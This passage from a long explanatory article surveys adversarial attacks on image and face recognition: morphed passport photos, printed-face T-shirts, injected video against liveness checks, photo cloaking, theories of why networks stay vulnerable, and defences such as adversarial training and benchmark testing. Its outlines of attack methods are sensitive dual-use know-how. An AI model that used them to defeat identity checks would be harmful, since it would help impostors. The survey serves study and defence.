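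A stricter threshold makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. The region needs at least *dτ²* dimensions, where *d* is 512 and *τ* is the threshold, so it needs 82 dimensions at a threshold of 0.40 and 128 at 0.50. Kim and colleagues warn that raising the threshold of an existing network would also reject many genuine users. When they trained a network from the start for a higher threshold, the attack's success rate fell by more than 80%. A service could also give the attacker less information by returning only "match" or "no match", or by adding noise to its scores.

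### Morphed passport photographs

A morph is a photograph that blends the faces of two people, and making one requires no knowledge of the recognition system. If two strangers' photographs score 0.15 against each other, their embeddings are 81 degrees apart. An embedding exactly halfway between them would be about 41 degrees from each and score 0.76 with both. A real morph doesn't land exactly in the middle, and a new photograph of either person adds variation, but the 0.40 threshold leaves a wide margin for these differences. Raising the threshold above 0.76 to stop the ideal morph would also reject the genuine user who scored 0.70.

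A morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces. If a passport office accepts one, it issues a genuine passport that both people can use. A border guard comparing either person with the photograph is also likely to see a resemblance. Morphs work best when the two people are of the same sex and similar in age and race. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, explain that people with little technical skill can make them using phone apps and desktop programs. Nobody knows how common morphs are. Border and immigration staff found the known cases through ordinary checks, and in 2018 *Der Spiegel* reported that activists had got a blended photograph into a passport.

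Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* describes results that Mei Ngan of NIST presented for five leading developers. Their algorithms miss far fewer genuine matches than they did seven years ago, but are little, if any, less vulnerable to morphs. This is probably because software that tolerates ageing, bad light and a new beard also tolerates a face blended with somebody else's.

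Software looks for morphs in two ways. Single-image detection examines only the suspect photograph for traces of blending. Differential detection compares it with a trusted picture of the same person, such as one taken at a border gate. In early tests of single-image detection, Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, found that the algorithms generally missed more than 88% of morphs when limited to wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. The exception, an algorithm from the University of Bologna, missed 5% of a set of morphs made with the university's own technique.

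By August 2025 the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs at the same 1% false alarm rate, but only if their developers had trained them on the program that made the morphs. On unfamiliar programs, NIST found that accuracy could drop to well below 40%. The best differential detectors caught 72% to 90% across programs. They compare identities instead of looking for traces of a particular tool, so a new tool affects them less. *FATE MORPH*, NIST's ongoing comparison of these detectors, added its latest algorithm in January 2026 and now allows a false alarm rate of only 0.3%.

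The false alarm rate determines how much work a detector creates. A passport office with 10,000 applications a day would have to investigate about 100 honest applicants at a rate of 1% and about 30 at 0.3%. Ngan and Grother advise setting the detector so that staff can handle the alarms. They also list clues for investigators: a missing mole or scar, a different ear, or a match score too low for the same person and too high for a stranger. None of these is proof; ageing, for example, can also cause an in-between score. The better remedy is to take the photograph at the passport office, so that applicants cannot submit their own.

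### Checks for a live person

Because a printed photograph or a good mask can pass the matching step, systems add a separate test for whether a live person is present, called a liveness check or presentation attack detection. Some tests detect signs of paper, a screen or a mask, such as flatness, glare or unnatural texture. In others, the user must blink or turn their head, or a camera measures depth. Testers report two error rates: the share of false faces accepted and the share of real people rejected.

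A face printed on a T-shirt can mislead a face recognition system. Biometric Update's *T-Shirts have become a facial recognition threat* describes a study at the Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences in which eight people wore 100 shirts printed with faces. Three common face detectors found the printed face more than 99% of the time on average. If the wearer covered their own face or tilted their head, the system was likely to match the face on the shirt. The shirts don't need a specially computed pattern, and the wearer can hide one under a jacket until it is needed.

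The researchers' remedy was to have software locate the person as well as the face, and to treat a face in the middle of someone's chest as suspicious. In a test, this caught every shirt in more than 1,600 shirt pictures and wrongly flagged none of 152 ordinary ones. But 152 pictures are too few to show much about false alarms in a crowd, where one person's face often appears in front of another's body.

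Liveness checks rely on the picture coming from the camera. In an injection attack, software feeds a recorded or generated video into the system in place of the camera's signal. *AdvFaces* (2019) distinguishes between showing a false face to the camera and inserting an altered image after the camera. The danger is greatest in remote identity checks, where applicants use their own phones and so control the device that captures the video. A video of a person who blinks and turns can pass a check for movement, and a small perturbation in the video doesn't have to remain effective after being printed or filmed.

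The countermeasure to injected video is to establish where the video came from. Ngan and Grother suggest photo booths that encrypt pictures and send them straight to the agency, or phone apps with defences against injection, but they trust both less than a photograph taken in front of a trained official. Neither liveness checks nor secure cameras detect a patch on a real person's forehead, because that person is alive and in front of the camera.

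### Altering one's own photographs

The same mathematics can protect people from a company that collects their pictures without asking. In 2020 Shan and colleagues released Fawkes, a program that makes small changes to a user's photographs before the user posts them, a practice often called cloaking. The changes move the embedding of each photograph towards that of a different person, so a face recognition system built from the photographs learns a false position for the user. When a street camera later takes an unaltered picture, its embedding lies somewhere else and the system finds no match. Fawkes is therefore a form of training-data poisoning carried out by the people in the data. LowKey, which followed in 2021, computes its changes against several networks and on blurred copies too, so that the protection depends less on one system.

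Cloaking has a weakness that better perturbations can't fix. The user has to alter a picture before posting it, but the company can choose its network afterwards. It can keep the posted files, wait for a better network and compute all the embeddings again, so the protection has to transfer to a network that did not exist when the user posted the picture. Because Fawkes is public, the company can also, without waiting, run it on its own photographs and train a network to place the altered and unaltered versions together. In 2021 Radiya-Dixit, Tramèr and colleagues tested Fawkes and LowKey and found that both newer networks and networks retrained in this way could undo the protection.

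Cloaking can also fail because of unaltered pictures. A search usually relies on the best match among a person's stored photographs, so one uncloaked picture from a friend's account or an old school website can be enough to identify them. Croft also found in tests that changing the face detector can restore many matches without retraining. A user could cloak new photographs with a newer tool, but copies that a company saved in 2020 would still have only the cloaking applied by then.

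## Why training on varied conditions leaves the weakness in place

Developers usually crop, turn, recolour and blur the photographs they use to train recognition models, and the largest models learn from huge collections of web pictures taken in many places and kinds of light. This variety helps the models cope with ordinary difficulties such as bad light. Small calculated changes to a picture still mislead them, largely because varied training improves a model's average result, while an attacker looks for the specific changes that make it fail.

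### The average case and the worst case

Training on varied pictures lowers the average loss over the photographs and over the changes *t* that the software makes to them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta,\,t(x),\,y)\big]$$

The attacker takes the finished weights *θ* and solves a different problem for one photograph:

$$\max_{\lVert r\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+r,\,y)$$

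The average can be excellent while the maximum is terrible, provided the bad cases are too rare to turn up among the training variations. The cat-and-dog program shows how rare they can be. It has 150,528 weights of size 0.001, and an attacker with a budget of 4/255 can lower its score of 2 by 2.36. Suppose that random noise also changes every value by 4/255, but a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down. About half the changes then raise the score and half lower it. The remainder typically has this size:

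$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{4}{255}\times 0.001\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 0.006$$

Random changes leave the score between about 1.99 and 2.01. The attacker's changes are no larger, but their effect is about 388 times as great. When all the weights are the same size, this ratio is the square root of the number of colour values, here 150,528. It is smaller when a few weights dominate. For a CIFAR-10 picture with weights of equal size, it is about 55.

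Training on such noise therefore teaches the program almost nothing, because the loss barely changes. Adding more noisy copies does not help, because the chance that one random pattern lowers the score by 2 is less than 1 in 10<sup>23,000</sup>, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random changes. Heavier noise does not help much either. Even if it moved every value by the full range from black to white, the score would typically shift by only 0.39.

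Changes in light and pose alter pixels by much more than 4/255, but they do so in a coordinated way. Brightening a photograph adds the same amount to every value, which has no effect on the score if half the weights are positive and half negative. Suppose the training variations amount to 1,000 random directions in the space of possible pictures, and the program becomes completely insensitive to all of them. An attacker with a limit on straight-line distance would keep nearly all of the original effect:

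$$\sqrt{1-\frac{1{,}000}{150{,}528}}\approx 99.7\%$$

A classifier probably depends more on the ways photographs really differ than on random directions, so training on those differences could hinder an attacker more than training on random directions would. Training on real differences would still leave the attacker most directions to use.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compares calculated and random changes to a picture for linear classifiers. In its main example, the smallest calculated change that flips the answer has a length of 0.1 regardless of the number of pixels, while the random change needed grows with the number of pixels and is at least 15 times as long at 2,500 pixels. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the comparison to non-linear classifiers, where the result depends on how sharply the boundary between two labels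 curves. If it curves little, the classifier withstands random noise much better than a calculated change, like a linear one.

### What variety does buy

Around 2019, researchers built several image collections to test models on ordinary variation. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes one of them, Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C, as 75 common corruptions of ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues had people photograph household objects from odd angles and in unexpected rooms, and leading models scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on their usual tests. Alcorn and colleagues rotated 3D models of familiar objects. Networks that recognised an object in its normal pose misclassified it in 97% of all possible poses, having mostly learned the views that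 photographers choose.

Current models handle everyday pictures much better, but they still make visual errors that people would not expect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, some of them about pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which groups the questions into sets of four close variants and counts a set only if the model answers all four correctly on each of four tries.

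If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right in only about 61% of groups of 16. The errors therefore cluster on particular questions, and a model that misreads a picture once is likely to misread it again. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it does not show how often everyday pictures cause errors.

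Two other recent tests found that models share many of these errors. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models according to their cause. Visual perception accounted for 53%, and 20% of all failures came from misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed 461 of the 2,876 questions in all three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first or tied for first in 14 of 21 visual abilities but was behind another model in colour perception.

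All these errors happen without an attacker, and more varied training can make them rarer.

### How little carries over to attacks

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. It correctly classified 94.1% of unaltered test pictures, but under attack it classified 3.7% correctly at a budget of 3/255 and 0.7% at 8/255.

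They also tested a network trained on randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured pictures. They attacked it with a budget of 16/255 and then applied the same kinds of random change to the adversarial examples. The network still gave the attacker's chosen label for 95.1% of them. Training had made its answers stable under these changes, including its wrong answers.

Larger networks and larger image collections do not remove the problem. Gupta and Passerone tested ConvNeXt-L, a network with about 198 million weights, on ten ImageNet classes. Projected gradient descent attacks reduced its accuracy from 100% to 8.4%, but the perturbation budget was 0.1, more than six times the usual limit for ImageNet.

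*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compared four undefended classifiers on photographs of 30 kinds of food. One used CLIP's image encoder, whose training pictures were by far the most varied. At 64 by 64 pixels, an attacker needed about a third as much mean squared change per colour value to fool the CLIP classifier as to fool any of the others. At 400 by 400 pixels, it was the second easiest to fool. The networks also differ in design, and the CLIP version resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Still, the results show no sign that varied training data protects a model.

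Making a model more resistant to attacks does not always help it handle ordinary variation either. Gupta and Passerone cite work by Liu and colleagues, who found that adversarial training, which uses attacked pictures as training data, can make a model perform worse on some collections of unusual but unattacked pictures.

### Nearly linear networks

Goodfellow and colleagues' theory that a network behaves almost like a weighted sum over short distances explains how thousands of tiny changes add up. It also implies that one large step along the gradient should work about as well as many small ones. On ConvNeXt-L, the single-step method left accuracy at 89.4%, while recomputing the gradient after each step reduced it to 8.4%. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) treat the greater success of many-step attacks as evidence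 against the linear theory. Their objection is strong at a budget of 0.1 but weaker at small budgets, where a straight-line approximation should be more accurate.

The theory also does not explain why the weights have the values they do. If the cat-and-dog program gave cats a score of 200 instead of 2, a shift of 2.36 would be harmless. Tanay and Griffin argued in 2016 that linearity alone does not explain the weakness. In their account, the boundary between two classes tilts until it lies close to the photographs in directions along which photographs hardly vary. The tilt causes no errors on ordinary pictures, so training does not correct it, but an attacker can push a photograph across the boundary with a small change in one of those directions.

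### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Training may have a good reason to use such directions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that really do help to identify their subjects, although people do not use them. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

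$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert r\rVert\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+r)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature is one that passes only the test for usefulness. An example similar to one that Tsipras and colleagues had used earlier shows why training picks up such features. Suppose ear shape identifies cats and dogs correctly 90% of the time. Each picture also contains 1,000 independent faint patterns, which average +0.1 in cats and −0.1 in dogs but vary by about 1 from picture to picture. A single pattern barely helps to tell cats from dogs, but the sum of all 1,000 averages +100 for cats, with a typical variation of about 32, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A program trained only for accuracy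 will therefore rely more on the sum than on the ears.

An attacker who shifts every pattern by 0.2 in the wrong direction moves the cats' average from +100 to −100, and the program is then wrong 99.9% of the time. Random shifts of the same size leave it right 99.9% of the time. Training with random noise therefore doesn't push the program back to using the ears instead of the patterns.

### The relabelled photographs

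Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with an experiment that should fail if adversarial perturbations are meaningless. For each training picture of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, they chose a class at random, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They added a small perturbation that made the classifier label it "cat", and saved the picture with that label. To a person, the saved pictures looked like normal photographs with wrong labels. They then trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

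The network trained on the relabelled pictures classified 63.3% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, training on relabelled pictures gave 87.9% and normal training gave 96.6%. The network had learned to recognise real cats from pictures in which a perturbation was the only consistent sign of a cat.

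The perturbations could have carried some visible signs of the chosen class into the pictures, and Goh found that a network could learn a little from this leak. A second version of the experiment deals with this by replacing the random choice with a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "frog". Because the visible evidence then points consistently to the wrong class, a network that relied on it would call real dogs frogs. The new network still got 43.7% of the unaltered photographs right. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions and got 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the second.

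Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar photographs would find similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

### Errors peculiar to one network

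Some adversarial examples do not fit this explanation. In 2019 Nakkiran computed perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained the same way, and found that a new network learned nothing useful from them. Crawford and colleagues also repeated this test and got accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. They call such examples bugs, and varied conditions affect them very differently. When the team randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured them, the attacked network went back to the right answer 85.7% of the time.

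To find out how common bugs are, the researchers trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. They took an adversarial example to exploit a pattern in the photographs if it also changed the average answer of these four, and counted it as a bug if that average barely changed. Bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255 but only 0.2% at 8/255.

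A change to the training method can remove most bugs without removing the main weakness. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights that can shift slightly without raising the loss much. At an attack strength of 1/255, it raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs among successful attacks to 27.8%. At 8/255, accuracy was 0.6%, about the same as with ordinary training. The smallest change needed to alter the patterns that the networks share averaged about 3/255 with both methods.

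These results largely explain the benefits and limits of varied training. Random crops and colour changes undo many accidental errors of a single network, but they also favour patterns that survive cropping and recolouring, including many non-robust features. However, the evidence comes from CIFAR-10 and a collection of house-number photographs, and the test for bugs assumes that networks with different starting weights learn nearly the same boundaries, which may not hold for every design.

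Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. They rebuilt each picture to keep only the features used by a network that already resisted attacks, then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new network kept 42.2% accuracy against perturbations of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on ordinary pictures. At 8/255, it kept only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network, and most successful attacks still exploited non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues think that a visible feature can consist of many faint ones, so a new network can learn the faint ones even from filtered pictures.

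### Does high dimension make errors inevitable?

Another group of explanations blames the number of pixel values, whatever the network has learned. Gilmer and colleagues showed that even very accurate classifiers have adversarial examples when the data lie on two high-dimensional spheres, one inside the other. Shafahi and colleagues proved a more general result for pictures with *n* values between 0 and 1. Take any classifier and any class to which it assigns less than half of all possible pictures. The probability that a picture from the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within a straight-line distance *s* is at least:

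$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi s^2}}{2\pi s}$$

*U* is the greatest density of the class, relative to a class spread evenly over all possible pictures. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a distance *s* of about 1.74. For an evenly spread class, *U* is 1, and the formula leaves at most about 7 pictures in a million safe, whatever the training method.

Photographs are nothing like evenly spread, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues showed in June 2026. They drew the tightest box they could around each class in three collections of pictures and measured how fast its volume shrinks as the number of values grows:

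$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{n}$$

For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, *λ* averaged 0.80. *U* is then at least *e*<sup>0.80 × 3,072</sup>, or about 10<sup>1,067</sup>. This makes the lower limit on the probability a huge negative number, so the theorem gives no useful limit for such pictures. At 96 by 96 pixels, *λ* rose to 2.91, so the larger pictures are even further from the theorem's assumptions.

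The estimates are rough because the team had to fill each class with at least 30,000 flipped, rotated or otherwise altered copies of a few hundred to a few thousand original images. Real classes may be more varied. But for the theorem to apply to the perturbations that the team measured, *λ* would have to be at least several hundred times smaller, and the estimates are unlikely to be wrong by that much.

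This does not prove that robust recognition is possible. Pal and colleagues showed that a robust classifier can exist only if a class occupies a tiny share of all possible pictures. The classes must also lie far enough apart, which is hard to measure for real photographs. Trusov and colleagues, who blame the training, argue that a correct rule must exist because people still recognise the altered pictures, and that a large enough network has been proved able to come as close as desired to any continuous rule. Their argument depends on people being unaffected by the changes.

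Image size still affects robustness in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. As resolution increased, the mean squared change that fooled the most robust network at each size in 90% of cases fell by a factor of about 6 for food photographs, and by a factor of more than 20 for the task of identifying which of ten AI image generators had made a picture.

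Part of this fall is expected because the larger pictures have 39 times as many values, so the same straight-line distance spread over all of them would give a mean squared change 39 times smaller. The actual fall was less than that, so the attacker had to move further in total but could change each value less. The effect was strongest on the generator task, which depends on faint traces, as one would expect from the theory of non-robust features. The team leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the pictures or the design of the networks.

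### How much of picture space one class fills

Salvatore and colleagues measured the space that the network assigns to a class, instead of the space that real photographs of the class occupy. They took all the possible pictures to which a network gives one label with more than 90% confidence, and asked in how many directions these pictures vary. To collect examples, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was, say, 90% sure of "cat". They then calculated:

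$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j v_j\big)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}$$

Here *v<sub>j</sub>* is the variance of the collected pictures along direction *j*. The result is 1 if the pictures vary along only one direction, and 3,072 if they vary equally in every possible direction for a CIFAR-10 picture.

A standard CIFAR-10 network had 94.78% accuracy on clean pictures and 0% on adversarial ones. The pictures it assigned to one class varied in about 3,060 directions (*d*), while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. Another method, based on distances between neighbouring pictures, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the pictures that a standard network confidently assigned to one class varied in more than 130,000 of 150,528 directions, compared with about 20 for photographs.

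CLIP's broad training did not prevent this weakness. The pictures its encoder matched closely to "a photo of a bedroom" all looked like noise and varied in more than 135,000 directions. The same was true of the pictures it matched to a string of meaningless letters.

If the region for one class extends in almost every direction, no picture can be far from it. The average squared distance between two random pictures is 512. In a simplified model with oval regions, the average squared distance from a random picture to a class falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072.

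The team then checked 18 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to more than 70%. In the more robust networks, the regions had fewer dimensions and were farther away, but even in the most robust networks they had about 250 dimensions. Some of the collected pictures looked to a person like a deer, a dog or a horse, but only in a few of those networks' classes with the fewest dimensions.

However, the number of dimensions, *d*, and the distance to the class partly measure the same thing, so their agreement across 18 networks is weaker evidence than it seems. Random noise already varies almost equally in every direction. If a network needs only a tiny change to turn noise into "cat", the collected pictures are still nearly noise, and *d* will be close to 3,072. The team also found that distances measured from real photographs closely tracked those measured from noise, so the short distances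 are not peculiar to noise.

The finding also counts against the idea that varied training fails only because it covers too little of the right part of the space of possible pictures. On this account, photographs occupy a thin sheet within that space, and networks behave erratically off the sheet because their training included nothing there. CLIP learned from an enormous range of pictures, yet its regions still fill nearly the whole space. Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the sheet itself.

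### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these explanations are compatible, because they answer different questions. In the example with 1,000 faint patterns, the program is linear, uses features that people ignore, and needs many dimensions to hold them all. A network of this kind would also accept many noise pictures as cats, because it does not require a cat to have ears. Salvatore and colleagues disagree, arguing that reliance on particular features cannot explain why more robust networks shrink the whole region they assign to a class. But a network that stopped using thousands of faint patterns would also have thousands fewer ways to reach the answer "cat", which might be why its region shrinks.

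Two claims conflict with the rest. If the inevitability theorems applied to photographs, no change to the data or the training could help much, whereas the other explanations leave room for improvement. If every adversarial example were an accident of one network, the new networks would have learned nothing from the relabelled photographs, and attacks would transfer less widely than they do. Such accidents account for many of the weakest attacks but very few at the usual limits on perturbation size.

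Lack of data could also contribute. Schmidt and colleagues proved that in one simple model, learning to resist attacks takes many more examples than learning to be accurate, and that the ratio grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. This would help explain why a collection large enough for high accuracy is too small for robustness. It does not imply that more pictures would make ordinary training robust, since ordinary training still rewards the use of faint patterns that improve accuracy.

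It is harder to tell whether large class regions cause the weakness or only accompany it, because none of the developers of the 18 networks set out to make the regions smaller. Training a network directly for smaller regions, without attacked pictures, would test the claim of Salvatore and colleagues. If they are right, the network should become more robust. Measuring the regions of a network trained on the filtered photographs would test the opposite view. If they were smaller than those of an ordinary network, removing non-robust features would be enough to shrink them.

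## What defences achieve and what they cost

Ordinary training leaves networks open to attack because it lowers the average loss without searching for the worst case. Adversarial training, the most successful defence so far, adds that search.

### Training on attacked pictures

Goodfellow's group trained networks on adversarial examples as early as 2014. Mądry's group gave the method its standard form in 2017, as a problem with two levels:

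$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert r\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+r,\,y)\Big]$$

At the inner level, the software attacks each training photograph *x* with label *y* by looking for the perturbation *r* within the budget that raises the loss most, usually with a few steps of projected gradient descent. At the outer level, it adjusts the weights *θ* to lower the loss on the perturbed photographs, which keep their correct labels. It then computes new perturbations for the next update, because the old ones may no longer be the most harmful after the weights change.

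Ordinary training needs one pass forwards and one back through the network for each picture. Adversarial training with a ten-step search for each adversarial example adds ten more of each, so it takes about eleven times as much computing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* that published estimates range from 3 to 30 times. They reduced the computing enough to train a network of about a billion weights on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. Most of the training used pictures shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and a two-step attack, and a short final stage used larger pictures and three steps.

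The largest network classified 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, and 71.0% under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. The best earlier model reached 59.6% under the same attack, with about a twelfth of the computing. Varied training data also helped, although it does little for robustness in ordinary training. When Wang and colleagues added a collection ten times the size of the usual one, a smaller network's accuracy under attack rose from 54.7% to 56.1% with the same amount of training.

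Adversarial training works best against the kind of change used in training. Wang and colleagues trained networks only against changes with a limit on each colour value, then tested them against changes with a limit on their sum. The second limit lets an attacker raise 75 colour values from zero to full brightness and leave the other 150,000 unchanged. The largest network's accuracy fell to 46.7%, and the earlier models in the comparison scored between 14.7% and 33.8%. A developer who expects several kinds of attack can train against all of them, but each one adds to the cost.

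### AutoAttack and the RobustBench ranking

*Auto-ART* (2026) lists the four attacks that AutoAttack runs with fixed settings. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step size automatically. One of these raises the ordinary loss. The other uses the raw class scores divided by their spread, so making all of a network's scores larger does not defeat it. FAB looks for the smallest change to a picture that changes its label, and Square Attack works without gradients. A picture counts as correctly classified only if the network labels it correctly under all four attacks.

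The *RobustBench* tutorial tests an adversarially trained network on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures. The network classified 46 of them correctly before any attack. The first attack fooled it on 19 of these and the second on one more, which left 26 correct, or 52% of the 50. Plain projected gradient descent had left 58% correct on the same pictures, so a developer who used only that attack would have reported a higher accuracy.

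AutoAttack cannot test every defence fairly, so the ranking accepts only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same picture, and do not run a search before producing an output. Defences that break these rules often just make the attacker's gradient hard to compute. The ranking also publishes a "best known" figure for each network, the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured with AutoAttack or an attack designed for that network.

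### Defences that only hid the gradient

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest of eight levels before the network sees the picture. A tiny change to a value usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But the network behind the rounding is as weak as before. An attacker can apply the real rounding on the forward pass and compute the gradient on the backward pass as if the rounding had changed nothing. This method, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works because the rounded picture is close to the original. If a defence adds random noise instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, as for a printed object seen from many angles.

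In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used such methods in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks but had not been proven to do so. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

The RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 still contains published defences with almost no robustness. One network has 93.79% clean accuracy but 0.26% robust accuracy. Another, k-Winners-Take-All, scored 18.50% under AutoAttack and then 7.40% after a tester repeated Square Attack from 30 starting points. Adversarial training has held up much better. The list's version of the 2017 network by Mądry's group scores 44.04%, close to the 45.8% in the group's own tests.

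Standard tests can still overstate how robust a defence is. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, adds a step to an adversarially trained network. The step replaces internal values close to their average with the average, so small changes to those values disappear. The output is constant across that range, so the gradient there is zero. MeanSparse set records under AutoAttack, but it lost its lead when testers combined the improved gradient descent with BPDA.

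| Test pictures | Network without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. RobustBench attributes the fall there, from 44.78% to 42.25%, to the tailored attack. On all three collections, the network was slightly less robust with the extra step than without it. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone and so still names MeanSparse networks as the most robust in every category.

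### The best current figures

Ranked by the best known figures, the leading CIFAR-10 network is a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues, with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It was trained on 300 million synthetic pictures from an image generator, in addition to CIFAR-10's own 50,000. The leading ImageNet network scores 78.62% on unaltered photographs and 59.68% under attack. The network by Wang and colleagues is not in the ranking. Its robust accuracy of 71.0% was measured with AutoAttack on a test set of the same size, and a tailored attack could lower it.

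In June 2026, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues reported 74.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*. Their network adds random noise to each picture, and its accuracy fell to 73.00%, just below the existing record, when the attack averaged over that noise. Training it took about a third of the computation used for the record holder.

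A perfect score may not be possible. Stalder and colleagues cite an estimate by Bartoldson's group that people would get only about 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures right under these attacks, because a change of 8/255 can sometimes make such a small picture ambiguous. The leading network still scores well below that.

An attacker who can choose among pictures succeeds more often than these averages suggest. The leading CIFAR-10 network resists attack on about 79% of the pictures it classifies correctly before they are altered. An attacker with ten such pictures needs only one to work, and if the outcomes were independent, at least one would work about 91% of the time.

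Robustness also drops as the number of classes grows. One 2023 method produced networks of the same design for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 50 million synthetic images for each. Robust accuracy was 70.69% with 10 classes and 42.66% with 100. CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many real training images per class, so the number of classes may not be the only cause of the drop.

### The loss of ordinary accuracy

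The earlier example with ears and faint patterns shows why a robust network may have to give up some accuracy. During adversarial training, the patterns point to the wrong animal in every attacked picture. The outer level therefore reduces their weights until the program relies on the ears, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures drops from 99.9% to 90%.

Papers on defences usually report clean and robust accuracy for the defended network but not what the same network would have scored without the defence. In July 2026 Bunzel supplied this missing figure for 184 of 186 defended models. The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, compared first with an undefended network of the same or a similar design and then with the best ordinary classifier of any design.

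| Test pictures and limit | Models | Mean robust accuracy | Loss against a matched network | Loss against the best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

For 94 of the 184 models, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact design and used one for a closely related design instead. Without those models, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points, while the CIFAR-10 losses grow slightly. All the ImageNet matches are exact. The comparison figures come from published papers and model collections whose training methods differ, so small differences between models mean little.

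Whether the loss is worth bearing depends on how often attacks occur. If a share *q* of all pictures is attacked, the defended network gets more pictures right overall when:

$$q > \frac{d}{d+R}$$

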